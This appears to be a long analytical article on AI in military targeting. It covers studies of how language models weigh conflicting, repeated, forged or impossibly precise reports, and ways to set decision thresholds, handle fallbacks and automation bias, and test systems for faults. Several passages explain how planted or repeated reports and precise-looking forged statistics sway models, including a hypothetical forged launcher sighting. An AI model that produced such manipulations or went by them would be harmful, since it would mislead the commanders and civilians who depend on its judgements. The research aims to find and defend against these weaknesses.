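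The three judges, GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also among the nine models tested. They might favour plans written in their own style, which makes Claude's first place less certain. This bias would matter less for the fall in Claude's score, because the same judges marked its plans in every condition. Li and colleagues compared judges with human experts on 27 scenarios. With the experts' checklist, Claude agreed with the experts on 25 and DeepSeek on 23. But those judges were assessing legal violations, which are easier to put into a yes-or-no checklist than the quality of a plan.

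The researchers ran the models in January and February 2026 and call the results a snapshot. Developers have since released successors to the leading models. These may do better, but no one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with them. Drinkall's earlier simulations tested which targets models chose in a crisis and how much civilian harm they accepted, so they don't fill this gap.

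### Forecasting a war from the news

WARBENCH's false reports are artificial, but *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested five models on real news about the war with Iran as it developed. For each of 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March 2026, the models received only articles published earlier. The collection grew from 158 articles to 1,787, although the models received at most about 120,000 tokens at a time, with the newest articles first. They estimated probabilities for 42 events, such as Iranian attacks on shipping or British entry into the war. Because the war began after the models' training ended, they could not have memorised the outcomes.

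The models often differed in which signals they weighted most heavily. On 27 February, the day before the first strikes, news reports described both a huge American military build-up and progress in talks in Geneva. All five models rated strikes as likely. But when a separate question asked whether Washington might prefer sanctions or diplomacy, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave much more weight to the talks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 again answered that the build-up had made war hard to avoid. The researchers asked each question separately, so a model could give inconsistent answers.

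A few days later, the models assessed whether Britain would join the war directly. Gemini relied heavily on loud demands from opposition politicians. Claude and GPT-5.4 gave more weight to the lack of British warships in the Gulf and the government's decision to stay out of the first strikes.

In the study, a forecast's score is 1 minus the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so a 70% forecast of an event that occurs scores 0.70. The average score was 0.72, compared with 0.50 for someone who always answers 50%. Questions about energy and trade averaged 0.79, and those about political signals and the spread of the war averaged 0.67. Scores were lowest, at 0.55, on the date when nine countries were already involved and all the models rated further spread as likely.

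Li, Li and Zhou conclude that models are more reliable on economic consequences than on political intentions. This is plausible, but the economic average comes from only nine questions, and some were easy, such as whether attacks on tankers could make oil prices volatile. The scoring also rewards overconfidence. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% scores 0.58 on average, while a forecast of 100% scores 0.70, so a good score is not evidence of good calibration. Li, Li and Zhou treat the scores as secondary to their reading of the answers, partly because an event that had not happened by mid-March could still happen later.

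### Official sources and repeated reports

More controlled experiments can show what makes a model follow one report over another. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, used an existing collection of fictional people, buildings and organisations so that models could not rely on what they had learned in training. They made 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions by changing one detail at a time, such as a person's date of birth, and asked 13 openly available models which version was correct. They then attributed each version to an invented source and measured how much the probability of each answer changed.

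Eleven of the 13 models favoured both government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. This preference is often sensible, but it would probably have been wrong in Minab, where the official database still listed a military building and the school's own website was correct. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) warns that a model's sensitivity to such cues does not measure whether its answers are true.

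The preference for official sources was also easy to overturn. When the researchers showed a social media user's version twice and a government agency's version once, all 13 models favoured the social media user. Repeating the text added no evidence, but it moved the probability by about 30 percentage points on average. The models responded far more to a second copy of the text than to a second source. When two different users gave the same version in separate tables, the probability moved by 34 points, but when the researchers printed that version once with both users' names above it, the probability moved by 6 points and the models still favoured the government.

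The effect resembles the double counting of relayed position reports in fusion software, but copies are harder to recognise in ordinary text. A language model may receive the same sighting in a patrol report, a battalion summary and a daily briefing, each in different words. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which paraphrased documents supporting one argument outweighed distinct support for another, so removing only identical copies is not enough.

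These results are limited because the models were fairly small and had to choose an answer without reasoning step by step, and because real reports differ in style and plausibility as well as source. Larger models that reason before they answer may be less sensitive to repetition.

### Figures that cannot be right

A convincing style can also make a false report more influential. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on business and public health questions. In each trial, four people in a message thread gave different estimates of the same quantity, and the model had to produce one figure. In some trials, an analyst supported an estimate with impossible statistics. For example, the analyst claimed to have measured a company's customer retention rate to within 0.03 percentage points from a sample of 2,400 customers. A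 sample of that size has a margin of error of about 1.7 points, and the claimed precision would require about 8 million customers.

When Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed this claim alone, it identified the error every time. In the thread, the same claim influenced its estimate almost as much as a valid one. Pradhan and Goley measured influence on a scale from 0, where the model's figure matches the other sources, to 1, where it matches the analyst's. When no other source agreed with the analyst, Opus averaged 0.67 with impossible statistics and 0.68 with valid ones across all three subjects.

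In one trial, the other sources put the share of customers at about 82% and the analyst put it at 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the analyst's range was suspiciously narrow, but gave the analysis significant weight anyway and estimated 52 to 55%. Noticing an error doesn't help if the conclusion stays the same. In the customer trials, Opus's written reasoning questioned the impossible range in only about 15% of cases, and it still endorsed the analyst in about two-thirds of those, so it both noticed the problem and withheld its endorsement in only about 5% of all cases.

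The researchers also looked for signs of the error inside two open models. They trained a simple classifier on the numbers each model calculates as it processes text, to distinguish valid statistics from impossible ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored about 0.87 when the model processed the claim alone, but only 0.52 and 0.56 when it processed all four sources. The information may still have been present in a form this method could not detect.

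None of the trials involved military reports, but those could be forged in a similar way. A false report could give a missile launcher's position to the nearest metre and attribute it to a scout who saw the launcher through binoculars from 5 kilometres away. An analyst reading only this report would probably ask how the scout had measured the position, but a model merging it with 50 other reports might give it more weight because it is so precise.

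### Memory against documents

A model can also answer from what it learned in training instead of from the reports it receives. Suppose its training texts name one officer as the commander of a brigade, and a new report says that someone else took over last week. The model should use the new name if the report is true, but the enemy may have planted the report. What the model learned in training can be out of date, like an old record, but it has no date or source that anyone could look up.

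In 2024 Jian Xie and colleagues asked language models questions without any documents to find out what they had memorised, then gave them evidence for a different answer. The models usually switched to the new answer if the evidence was coherent and no other evidence contradicted it. When they received evidence for both answers, they tended to keep the memorised one. A planted report may therefore work best on a subject where the model has no other evidence. A true report of a recent change may fail to change the model's answer if an old document supports what the model memorised.

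A language model's answer alone often doesn't reveal where it came from. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) describes a way to estimate the source by having annotators score from 1 to 5 how much each document contributed to the answer. If one document scores 5 and the other 1, the answer relies on the first. If both score 1, it comes from the model's own memory. This could warn an officer that a confident summary of today's reports hardly uses them, but someone has to read every document to score it.

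### Declining to answer

When two equally plausible reports conflict and nothing else is known, the best answer is often that the question can't be answered yet. Schuster and colleagues repeated their test with that option. Without any information about the sources, eight of the 13 models gave it a probability below 10%, and seven of those gave it less than 3%. The highest figure was 59%, for Qwen2.5 32B. Naming the sources made little difference for most models. Larger models generally did better, but the largest OLMo-2 model gave the option only 0.2%.

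AbstentionBench, which researchers at Meta published in 2025, tested 20 models on many more kinds of question. Its 20 question sets include questions with no known answer, a false premise or too little detail. Training models to reason step by step made them 24% worse, on average, at declining to answer when they should. Training that makes a model better at solving problems may therefore also make it more likely to produce a solution when there isn't one.

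### What improves the answers

The simplest remedy is to give the model an instruction. Schuster and colleagues told models to identify the sources for each answer, assess their credibility and ignore simple repetition. This reduced the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to restore the models' original preferences. Pradhan and Goley found that telling models to think critically had almost no effect. They also tried a checklist that named the exact statistical errors to look for. The table shows the analyst's influence with and without the checklist, calculated from their figures.

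| Model | Impossible statistics, no checklist | Impossible, with checklist | Valid statistics, no checklist | Valid, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.48 |

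Pradhan and Goley conclude that the checklist produced blanket scepticism, because the models that gave much less weight to false statistics also gave less weight to valid ones. That seems too pessimistic, since the difference in weight between valid and impossible statistics grew for all six models, rising from 0.01 to 0.22 for Opus. But two models gave even the impossible statistics more weight than before. The checklist also requires someone to know the error in advance, which is rarely possible with an enemy's forgery.

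In WARBENCH, explicit reasoning, in which a model writes out its steps before it answers, raised plan quality by 0.02 on average across the five models that offered it, and legal compliance by 3.8 percentage points. Li and colleagues think that writing out the legal constraints made the models less likely to overlook them. But they measured these gains with full information, so the figures don't show whether reasoning helps when reports are missing or false. Even if it added 0.02 there too, that would be small compared with the 0.36 drop in Claude's score when reports were contradictory.

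Software can also point out contradictions by comparing each claim in an answer with each document separately, as *ConflictScore* (2026) does. This would at least show an officer that a summary mentions only one of two conflicting reports. But the method treats all documents as equally reliable. In a small trial, the researchers had a model rate how trustworthy its documents were before rewriting its answers to a general knowledge test. The score rose from 85.03 to 85.19, which is too little to show that the ratings helped. A model's ratings also may not match its behaviour. When Schuster and colleagues asked models which of two sources was more credible, the models' answers significantly contradicted the preference shown by their earlier choices in 38 of 195 comparisons.

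*Record Grouping* cites a 2026 study in which duplicate and paraphrased documents barely improved the accuracy of language models' answers, while varied documents improved it a great deal. In the bridge example, a new drone picture would help more than three more summaries of the villager's report. *Record Grouping* examines a way to control the weight of repeated reports by grouping records with a common source before the model uses them. This method requires a record of where each report came from, and a wrong grouping could make two independent sightings count as one.

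Retraining can reduce the effect of repetition more directly. Schuster and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same answer whether or not a document appeared twice, and also told it to consider credibility. When a government agency and an unnamed source disagreed, the combination cut the effect of repetition from about 46 percentage points to 10, while the model kept almost three-quarters of its original preference for the agency. The method also worked on types of source that were not in the training data. But the researchers don't know whether it would work on less tidy documents, and the training keeps the model's existing preferences among sources, including any that are wrong.

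## What to do with doubtful information

Abstention, which means not answering or acting because the information is too doubtful, can itself do harm. If a drone does not attack, the truck it was watching may drive away or start shelling a village, whereas an officer who gets no answer from a language model is no worse informed than before. Designers have to weigh the harm from abstaining against the harm from acting on wrong information.

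### How much doubt is too much

The computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out the standard rule in 1957 and developed it further in 1970. He was studying machines that read printed characters and could reject an illegible one. Suppose that a wrong attack costs 50 units, holding back costs 1, and a correct attack costs nothing. If the chance of an error is p, attacking costs 50p on average, which is less than 1 only if p is below 1/50. In general, the system should act only if

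probability of error < cost of holding back ÷ cost of a wrong action

If a mistaken attack counts as a loss of 50 and holding back as a loss of 1, the system should attack only when the chance of an error is below 2%. At 1%, the expected loss from attacking is 0.5, so the system should attack. At 5% it is 2.5, so the system should hold back. If the attack might kill many civilians and the commander sets the loss from an error at 500, the limit falls to 0.2%.

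No sensor can determine how bad each error is. In what many Western armies call mission command, a senior officer states the purpose of an operation and the acceptable risk, and leaves the method to subordinates. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that people should lead increasingly autonomous machines in much the same way, because controlling every step limits what the machines can do. An officer could state the acceptable risk by weighing the two errors against each other, but would then have to write down how many missed attacks are as bad as one attack on a family.

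The harm done by holding back also depends on the situation. A truck in a depot may still be there tomorrow, but a crew has to decide whether to fire at an incoming missile before it reaches their ship. Suppose that shooting down a friendly jet counts as 50 units of harm and failing to shoot at a real missile counts as 500. If the chance that the object is friendly is p, firing does 50p units of harm on average and holding fire does 500(1 − p). Firing does less harm on average until p reaches about 91%, so with these values the crew should fire even at an object that is 90% likely to be friendly. This helps to explain why crews who believe they are under attack shoot down friendly aircraft. Telling them to be more careful does little to prevent this, whereas a working IFF system makes them less uncertain about what the object is.

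### When the confidence figure is wrong

Chow's rule requires the real probability of an error, but the software has only the model's estimate. Suppose a model reports 99% confidence in each of 100 detections. The software calculates a 1% chance of error for each and attacks all 100, whether or not the estimate is accurate. If the model is well calibrated, one attack is wrong and the total cost is 50, half the cost of holding back every time. If only 90 of the detections are right, ten attacks are wrong and the total cost is 500, five times the cost of holding back.

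Overconfidence does no harm if it leaves the decision unchanged. If a model reports 95% confidence but is right only 80% of the time, the reported 5% chance of error is already above the 2% limit, so the software correctly holds back. Underconfidence usually does less harm than overconfidence that changes the decision. If a model reports 95% confidence but is right 99% of the time, the software holds back needlessly, and the average loss per target is 1 instead of 0.5. A designer who is unsure about the calibration therefore has a reason to set a stricter limit. But a stricter limit doesn't help when the model labels an unfamiliar picture with 99.9% confidence.

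The rule also depends only on average outcomes, so it sets the same limit for a fleet of drones with different recognition models as for one whose drones all carry the same model and may all make the same mistake at once. A commander might reasonably want a much lower limit for the second fleet.

### Fifty-eight warnings and nine errors

A system can also look for doubtful data before anyone launches a weapon. Suppose a headquarters has 1,000 targets, of which 10 rest on bad data, and a detector catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It misses one bad target and flags the other 9, along with about 49 sound ones, so only about 15% of its flags are right. That share depends heavily on how common bad data are.

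| Bad targets among 1,000 | Flags | Share of flags that are right | Bad targets missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 51 | 2% | 0 or 1 |
| 10 | About 58 | 15% | 1 |
| 100 | 135 | 67% | 10 |

With 10 bad targets, an officer who checks the flags finds five or six false ones for every real one. Overriding a flag without checking it is right about 85% of the time, so a busy officer may soon learn to do that. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes judgement as a resource that can run out, and checking 49 false flags uses up a lot of it.

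The flags are still useful. Without the detector, each target has a 1% chance of being based on bad data. That is within the 2% limit, so the rule allows all 1,000 attacks, and the ten wrong ones produce a loss of 500. With the detector, a flagged target has a 15% chance of being wrong and an unflagged one about 0.1%. If the headquarters drops every flagged target, the loss is about 58 from those targets and 50 from the bad target that the detector missed, or 108 in total.

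Sending flagged targets to human reviewers can be worse than dropping them. Suppose a wrong attack counts as a loss of 50 and a withheld target as a loss of 1. If the reviewers clear every sound target but catch only six of the nine bad ones, four wrong attacks go ahead, including one on a target that the detector missed. The total loss is 206, almost twice the loss from dropping every flagged target. The reviewers would have to catch about 89% of the bad targets they see for the review to be worthwhile. If a wrong attack counted as a loss of only 10, the same review would be better than dropping every flagged target, with a total loss of 46 compared with about 68.

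### Fallbacks and their dangers

Planners can easily remove a doubtful target from a list the day before an attack. Once a drone is in the air, it needs a fallback, an action its designers chose in advance for when the doubt is too great.

| Fallback | Useful if | Dangerous if |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | The target will stay and the drone is safe where it is | A threat is approaching or fuel is low |
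| Gather more data | Another sensor has different weaknesses | A closer look exposes the drone, or both sensors share a fault |
| Return to base | The drone still knows where the base is | A spoofer has shifted its position, or the enemy can follow it to its crew |
| Self-destruct | The ground below is empty and the drone must not be captured | People are below, or the enemy can trigger the doubt at will |
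| Hand over to a person | The radio link works and the person has time and other information | Jamming has cut the link, or the person has seconds and the same bad data |

Gathering more data is often the best choice, and its value can be calculated. Suppose a drone detects a truck, but there is a 10% chance that the object is something else. Attacking has an expected loss of 5, and holding back has a loss of 1. Checking with a second sensor adds 0.2 in fuel and risk. This sensor confirms 95% of real trucks and wrongly confirms 5% of other objects. It therefore confirms the detection 86% of the time, and the chance of an error is then only about 0.6%, so the drone can attack. Otherwise it holds back. The expected loss of this plan, including the check, is about 0.59, compared with 1 for holding back immediately. But if the second sensor shares the first one's fault and always confirms, the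 chance of error stays at 10%. The drone should then still hold back, and the check has added 0.2 to the loss without any benefit. If its software assumes that the sensors are independent, the drone attacks, which has a higher expected loss than holding back.

A missile has fewer options because it can't hover or land. If it rejects its target in the last few seconds, it still has to come down somewhere, so planners need to choose an empty field or a stretch of sea within reach in advance. A drone that has just rejected its satellite position may also struggle to return to base, since it needs a position to find the way.

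An enemy can exploit any of these fallbacks by creating the doubt that triggers it. A jammer that makes drones turn back can protect a depot more cheaply than a missile battery. Suppose the enemy jams 60 of 100 flights, and jammed drones would attack the wrong target 5% of the time if they carried on. If a missed attack counts as 1 unit of harm and an attack on the wrong target as 50, turning back does 60 units of harm in total and carrying on would be expected to do 150, so the drones should turn back. But if they turn back every day, the depot keeps supplying the enemy's guns, and each further missed attack may do more harm than the last. Once a missed attack does 2.5 units of harm, carrying on is expected to do no more harm than turning back, even with a 5% chance of error. A persistent jammer can therefore push a commander into accepting more risk when the data are worst.

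One partial remedy is to disable only the functions that rely on the doubtful information. A drone whose satellite position may be wrong could stop attacking fixed coordinates but continue to film the road and report what it finds. This helps less when the target's identity is in doubt, because the enemy may only want to prevent the attack.

### Handing the decision to a person

Designers give people two main roles. With a person "in the loop", the system waits for approval before it continues. With a person "on the loop", it continues unless the person stops it. Wood and Rebera point out that neither arrangement ensures that the person can intervene, since people may not understand the system or may be too slow to stop it. In their example of a successful check, recognition software misreads a video and flags an unarmed man as a threat, and a guard catches the error because the video shows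 no weapon. Repeated reviews of the school in Minab failed to correct its old label, although new satellite pictures would have contradicted it.

Automation bias can lead people to miss a machine's errors even when they have enough time to check. Psychologists distinguish acting on a machine's wrong advice from failing to act because the machine gave no alarm. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues measured both errors in a simple flight simulator. All the students had accurate instruments, and some also had a computer aid. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events that it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

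Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested a military task on a much larger group, 9,000 adults in nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. The participants identified aircraft with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly more likely to reject its advice, an error called algorithm aversion. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task and whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent also affected how much people relied on the advice.

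If this pattern holds for soldiers, a short introduction to AI might increase over-reliance. The survey can't establish that, because it compared different people and did not train anyone. Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to expect military personnel to differ from the public on such a task, but a later study casts doubt on that assumption. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same experiment to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each person identified an aircraft, received advice, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to misplaced trust or distrust.

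The cadets' training may explain this, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove it. The cadets took the survey in May 2025, nearly two years after Horowitz and Kahn reported the public's results, and many people had become familiar with chatbots by then. Fewer than half of the cadets the course director invited completed the survey. Those who did took about 12 minutes and were not under fire. The result is encouraging evidence about how educated young officers respond in calm conditions, but weaker evidence about how a tired crew would respond in the middle of the night.

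A more accurate machine can make the human check worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Suppose one recognition program is wrong 10% of the time and its operators catch 80% of the errors, so 2% of its labels are undetected errors. A better program is wrong only 4% of the time, but if its operators relax and catch only 40% of the errors, undetected errors rise to 2.4% of its labels.

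### Stanislav Petrov and the USS Vincennes

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received satellite warnings. The computer reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He was right. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds, and the system had classified it as rocket flames.

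Petrov had reasons from outside the warning system to doubt its alarm. He expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, he knew that the system was new and unreliable, and ground radars had not detected anything. If one in 1,000 real attacks would begin with only five missiles, while half of all false alarms would show that number, then seeing five missiles would multiply the odds of a false alarm by 500. Petrov later said that he had been far from certain.

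Less than five years later, people who distrusted or misread good data caused a disaster. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used. About seven minutes later the cruiser fired two missiles at the airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification. But the US Navy's inquiry found that the ship's recordings showed a climbing aircraft sending a civilian code, while crew members reported a descending aircraft with a military code. The crew therefore seem to have misread or ignored correct measurements more than they overruled a clear identification.

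The military code was probably real, but it came from another aircraft. An operator had left the IFF query aimed at the airfield, where a military plane on the ground may have answered it. After that report, the crew interpreted new information to fit an attack by an Iranian F-14 fighter. The inquiry called this "scenario fulfillment". The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, was also following the airliner and judged that it was not a threat.

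Distrusting the machine worked for Petrov, but distrust was part of the problem on the Vincennes, so his case does not show that people should distrust machines in general. In both cases people interpreted their displays according to what they expected. Petrov had a sound idea of how a nuclear war would start, while the Vincennes's crew, in the middle of a gun battle, expected an air attack that was not coming. Petrov also had evidence from a separate system, the ground radars. The cruiser's crew could have used their own recorded altitudes but misread them. Neither case shows how often human judgement succeeds, and Petrov is famous partly because he was right.

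### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Friendly fire in the 2026 war with Iran is a more recent example of how people perform. Three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait at about 7 a.m. local time on 2 March, during Iranian attacks with aircraft, missiles and drones. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), issued that day, blamed Kuwaiti air defences. By the next day, missiles from the ground were no longer the leading theory, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*.

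The Wall Street Journal's report that a Kuwaiti fighter may have been responsible is based on accounts from three people familiar with initial reports, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026). Ryan relays that they thought a single jet may have fired three missiles. The cause is still not public. The Congressional Research Service's list *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, records only "friendly fire".

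A former US fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a pilot should first query the other aircraft's IFF and, if there is no friendly reply, identify it by sight. It is unclear whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on. The former pilot thought it would be hard to mistake an F-15E for an Iranian aircraft. Because all six crew members survived, he or she guessed that small heat-seeking missiles had hit the jets from behind. If so, the attacker may have been close enough to identify them by sight, and an IFF failure alone would not explain the mistake.

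The day before, defences in Kuwait had failed in the opposite way. Just before 10 a.m. on 1 March, an Iranian drone hit a US command post at Port Shuaiba and killed six soldiers. According to an Army report described in The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), radar had not detected the drone, and a loudspeaker had announced an "all clear" about 20 minutes earlier. The report also found that American and allied forces had intercepted most of the Iranian attacks (CBS News, *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*).

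Air & Space Forces Magazine describes Kuwaiti forces as on edge after the deaths at the port. A pilot who feared missing another drone might have fired on weaker evidence. That would fit the example of the ship, in which greater harm from missing a real threat justifies firing with more doubt. But no published finding connects the two events.

By early October friendly fire had destroyed three of the four F-15Es lost in the war, all three in one incident. About 200 fighters had flown in the operation by 3 March, and pilots and gun crews must have recognised friendly aircraft correctly many times without anyone recording it. Without a count of those successes, we can't calculate a human error rate to compare with a machine's. Still, human misjudgement brought down three experienced air crews in allied airspace.

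### Could a machine judge better?

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers in some situations. A robot does not fear death, so it can wait for better evidence where a soldier would shoot first. It does not get angry, and it can combine more information from more sources than a person can in the same time. Arkin also expected a machine to avoid scenario fulfilment, of which he gave the Vincennes as an example. He cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, in which fewer than half agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect, and about one in ten reported mistreating them.

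Arkin's argument about self-preservation is the most convincing, because it changes the penalties in Chow's rule. A soldier at a checkpoint who waits a second too long may die, but an army can accept the loss of a robot. The penalty for holding back is therefore lower, and designers can require much stronger evidence before the robot fires. The argument applies less to a system that protects people. A computer on the Gettysburg would have had no life of its own to lose, but a missile would still have endangered the crew.

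A machine's lack of fear does not always prevent hasty decisions, because frightened people can pass on their haste through its settings. In 2003, the Patriot's broad criteria for recognising a missile led it to fire on a Tornado aircraft too early, as a nervous gunner might have. More information helps if the sources are independent and mostly accurate, but copied or forged reports can increase software's confidence in a wrong conclusion.

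In *Prediction and Judgment* (International Security, 2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay instead expect AI to increase the need for people, because war often lacks the good data and clear goals that automation needs. They treat AI as a way to make predictions more easily. A decision also needs data and judgement, which they define as deciding which outcomes matter and how much. When predictions become easier to make, armed forces make more of them, and good data and judgement become more valuable.

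Chow's rule separates prediction from judgement. A model can estimate the probability that a truck is an ambulance, but it can't learn from pictures of trucks that hitting an ambulance is 50 times as bad as missing an attack. Arkin could reply that laws and orders already express many such judgements, so a commander can put them into the machine before it takes off. That may be enough for a drone that patrols empty sea for an hour, but it is less likely to be enough for one that spends a week above a city, where a warehouse may become a shelter or a ceasefire may begin.

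Intentions are particularly difficult for machines to judge. Hughes describes a war game by the research organisation RAND in which players withdrew forces to calm a crisis, and machines tended to treat this as an advantage to exploit. Wood and Rebera go further and argue that human judgement in such situations cannot be reduced to rules, because if it could, engineers would probably have programmed those rules already. This argument is weak because neural networks learn to recognise trucks from examples, even though nobody has written down complete rules for doing so. Their better argument is that a system designed to identify lawful targets can be right about a soldier's status and still miss a reason not to shoot him.

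Goldfarb and Lindsay have the stronger case on deciding how bad each possible mistake would be, choosing where to use a weapon and recognising that the situation has changed. Arkin has the stronger case on brief decisions under fire, when human judgement is at its worst. But his case is mostly a prediction, since no public figures appear to compare people and machines on the same decisions in combat.

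### The hearing on targeting speed

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, discussed these questions at a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The official notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and an ethics centre at the University of Massachusetts Boston. None represented the Pentagon or a company that makes targeting software, so the hearing covered the concerns more fully than the replies to them.

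Software that proposes targets quickly can leave reviewers too little time to check them. If it proposes 100 targets an hour and a careful check takes ten minutes, the headquarters needs 17 reviewers working without breaks. With four reviewers, each target gets less than two and a half minutes. The headquarters can slow the software down, find more reviewers or accept worse checks. Hughes notes that people under time pressure tend to use mental shortcuts, which makes them less likely to think before they approve.

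It could also send only the doubtful targets to people. The detector from the earlier example would flag about six of every 100 targets, and one reviewer could spend ten minutes on each. The other 94 would go ahead without a human check. That is safe only if the detector can recognise the errors that matter, and it might never flag a target with a clear picture, valid coordinates and an old label.

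## Testing for bad data, and what the rules require

If a headquarters lets a detector choose which targets people check, it has to know beforehand which errors the detector misses. Armed forces usually try to find out through trials, in which testers run a system many times and use the number of failures to estimate how often it will fail in service.

### What 300 successful trials show

Suppose a drone completes 300 independent trials without choosing a wrong target. Its failure rate may still be above zero, because a drone that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 trials in a row (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. If a commander accepts a 2% chance of error, 150 successful trials are enough,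 but a limit of 0.2% requires 1,500, or about 2,400 if one of them fails.

The limit applies only to conditions like those in the trials, and only if the trials are independent. Suppose the testers fly 100 trials a day on three clear days in the same desert. If the weather determines whether the drone fails, trials on the same day tend to succeed or fail together, so the evidence is closer to three independent trials than to 300. After three successes and no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 63%.

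Ordinary trials are especially bad at finding failures that require several faults at once. If three faults each occur independently in 5% of test flights, all three will occur together in an average of one flight in 8,000. There is then a 96% chance that 300 test flights will never include all three. In war, a shared cause might produce all three every night.

Testing every combination of faults thoroughly is impractical. Ten faults can combine in 1,024 ways, including the case with no faults, and running 300 trials of each at 20 minutes per trial would take almost twelve years of continuous flying. Browne and Bailey expect that an AI system may need thousands of simulated sorties or test cases. Simulators make that practical, but they contain only the faults and surroundings that programmers thought of.

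### Causing faults on purpose

In fault injection, testers deliberately cause a fault. They run the same scenario with and without it, and record whether the system detected the fault, what the system did, and whether the result was dangerous. The examples below inject faults at several stages between the sensor and the action.

| Injected fault | Good response |
|---|---|
| The satellite position drifts by 1 m a step | An alarm before the drone leaves its safe corridor |
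| All friendly aircraft stop answering IFF queries | A warning that IFF has probably failed, so that the crew stops treating silence as a sign of an enemy |
| Four units relay the same sighting | The stated error stays the same |
| Smoke covers a familiar scene | Lower confidence, or a flag that the picture is unfamiliar |
| A depot has become a clinic, but the database still lists a depot | A request for a recent picture before anyone approves the target |

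The timing of a fault can matter as much as its type. In 2019 Saurabh Jha and colleagues injected faults into driving software from NVIDIA and Baidu. Several weeks of random faults revealed none that were critical to safety, probably because a car can correct most brief errors with its next measurement. The researchers then used a statistical model of the software to choose the faults and moments most likely to cause an accident, and found 561 safety-critical faults in less than four hours. A military tester could similarly cut off IFF just as friendly jets come in to land.

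The 561 faults don't give a failure rate, because the researchers were looking for the worst moments. A search like this can find only the kinds of fault its model includes.

Combination testing reduces the number of runs by putting several faults into each one. Testers can cover every pair of ten faults in six runs. The first run has no faults, and each fault then occurs in three of the other five. There are ten ways to choose three runs out of five, so each fault can have a different set. Any two of these sets share at least one run, so every pair of faults occurs together. Twelve well-chosen runs can cover every triple.

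This works well if most failures involve only a few conditions. In 2004 Richard Kuhn and two colleagues published an analysis of failures in several kinds of software. One or two conditions triggered 97% of the failures in recalled medical devices and 70% of those in a web server. None of the failures they examined required more than six. But these programs did not interpret pictures from a battlefield, where the number of possible conditions is far greater.

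The six-run plan also puts six faults into each of the last five runs. If the drone fails in all five, the testers need further runs to find out which faults caused the failures. If a pair of faults makes the drone fail only one time in ten, a single run will probably miss it.

On the USS Gettysburg, a test with both IFF and Link 16 not working would have covered only one pair of failures, but it might have prompted the crew to practise calling the carrier about unknown aircraft. A test of the electronics alone would still have missed the gaps in training and communication.

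### Letting someone attack the system

Enemies look for weaknesses that designers overlooked, so armed forces also use red teams, people who play the enemy and try to defeat a system. Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* describes how DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested software meant to detect approaching people. Engineers spent six days improving it while Marines walked around in front of the sensor. The Marines then tried to reach the sensor undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree.

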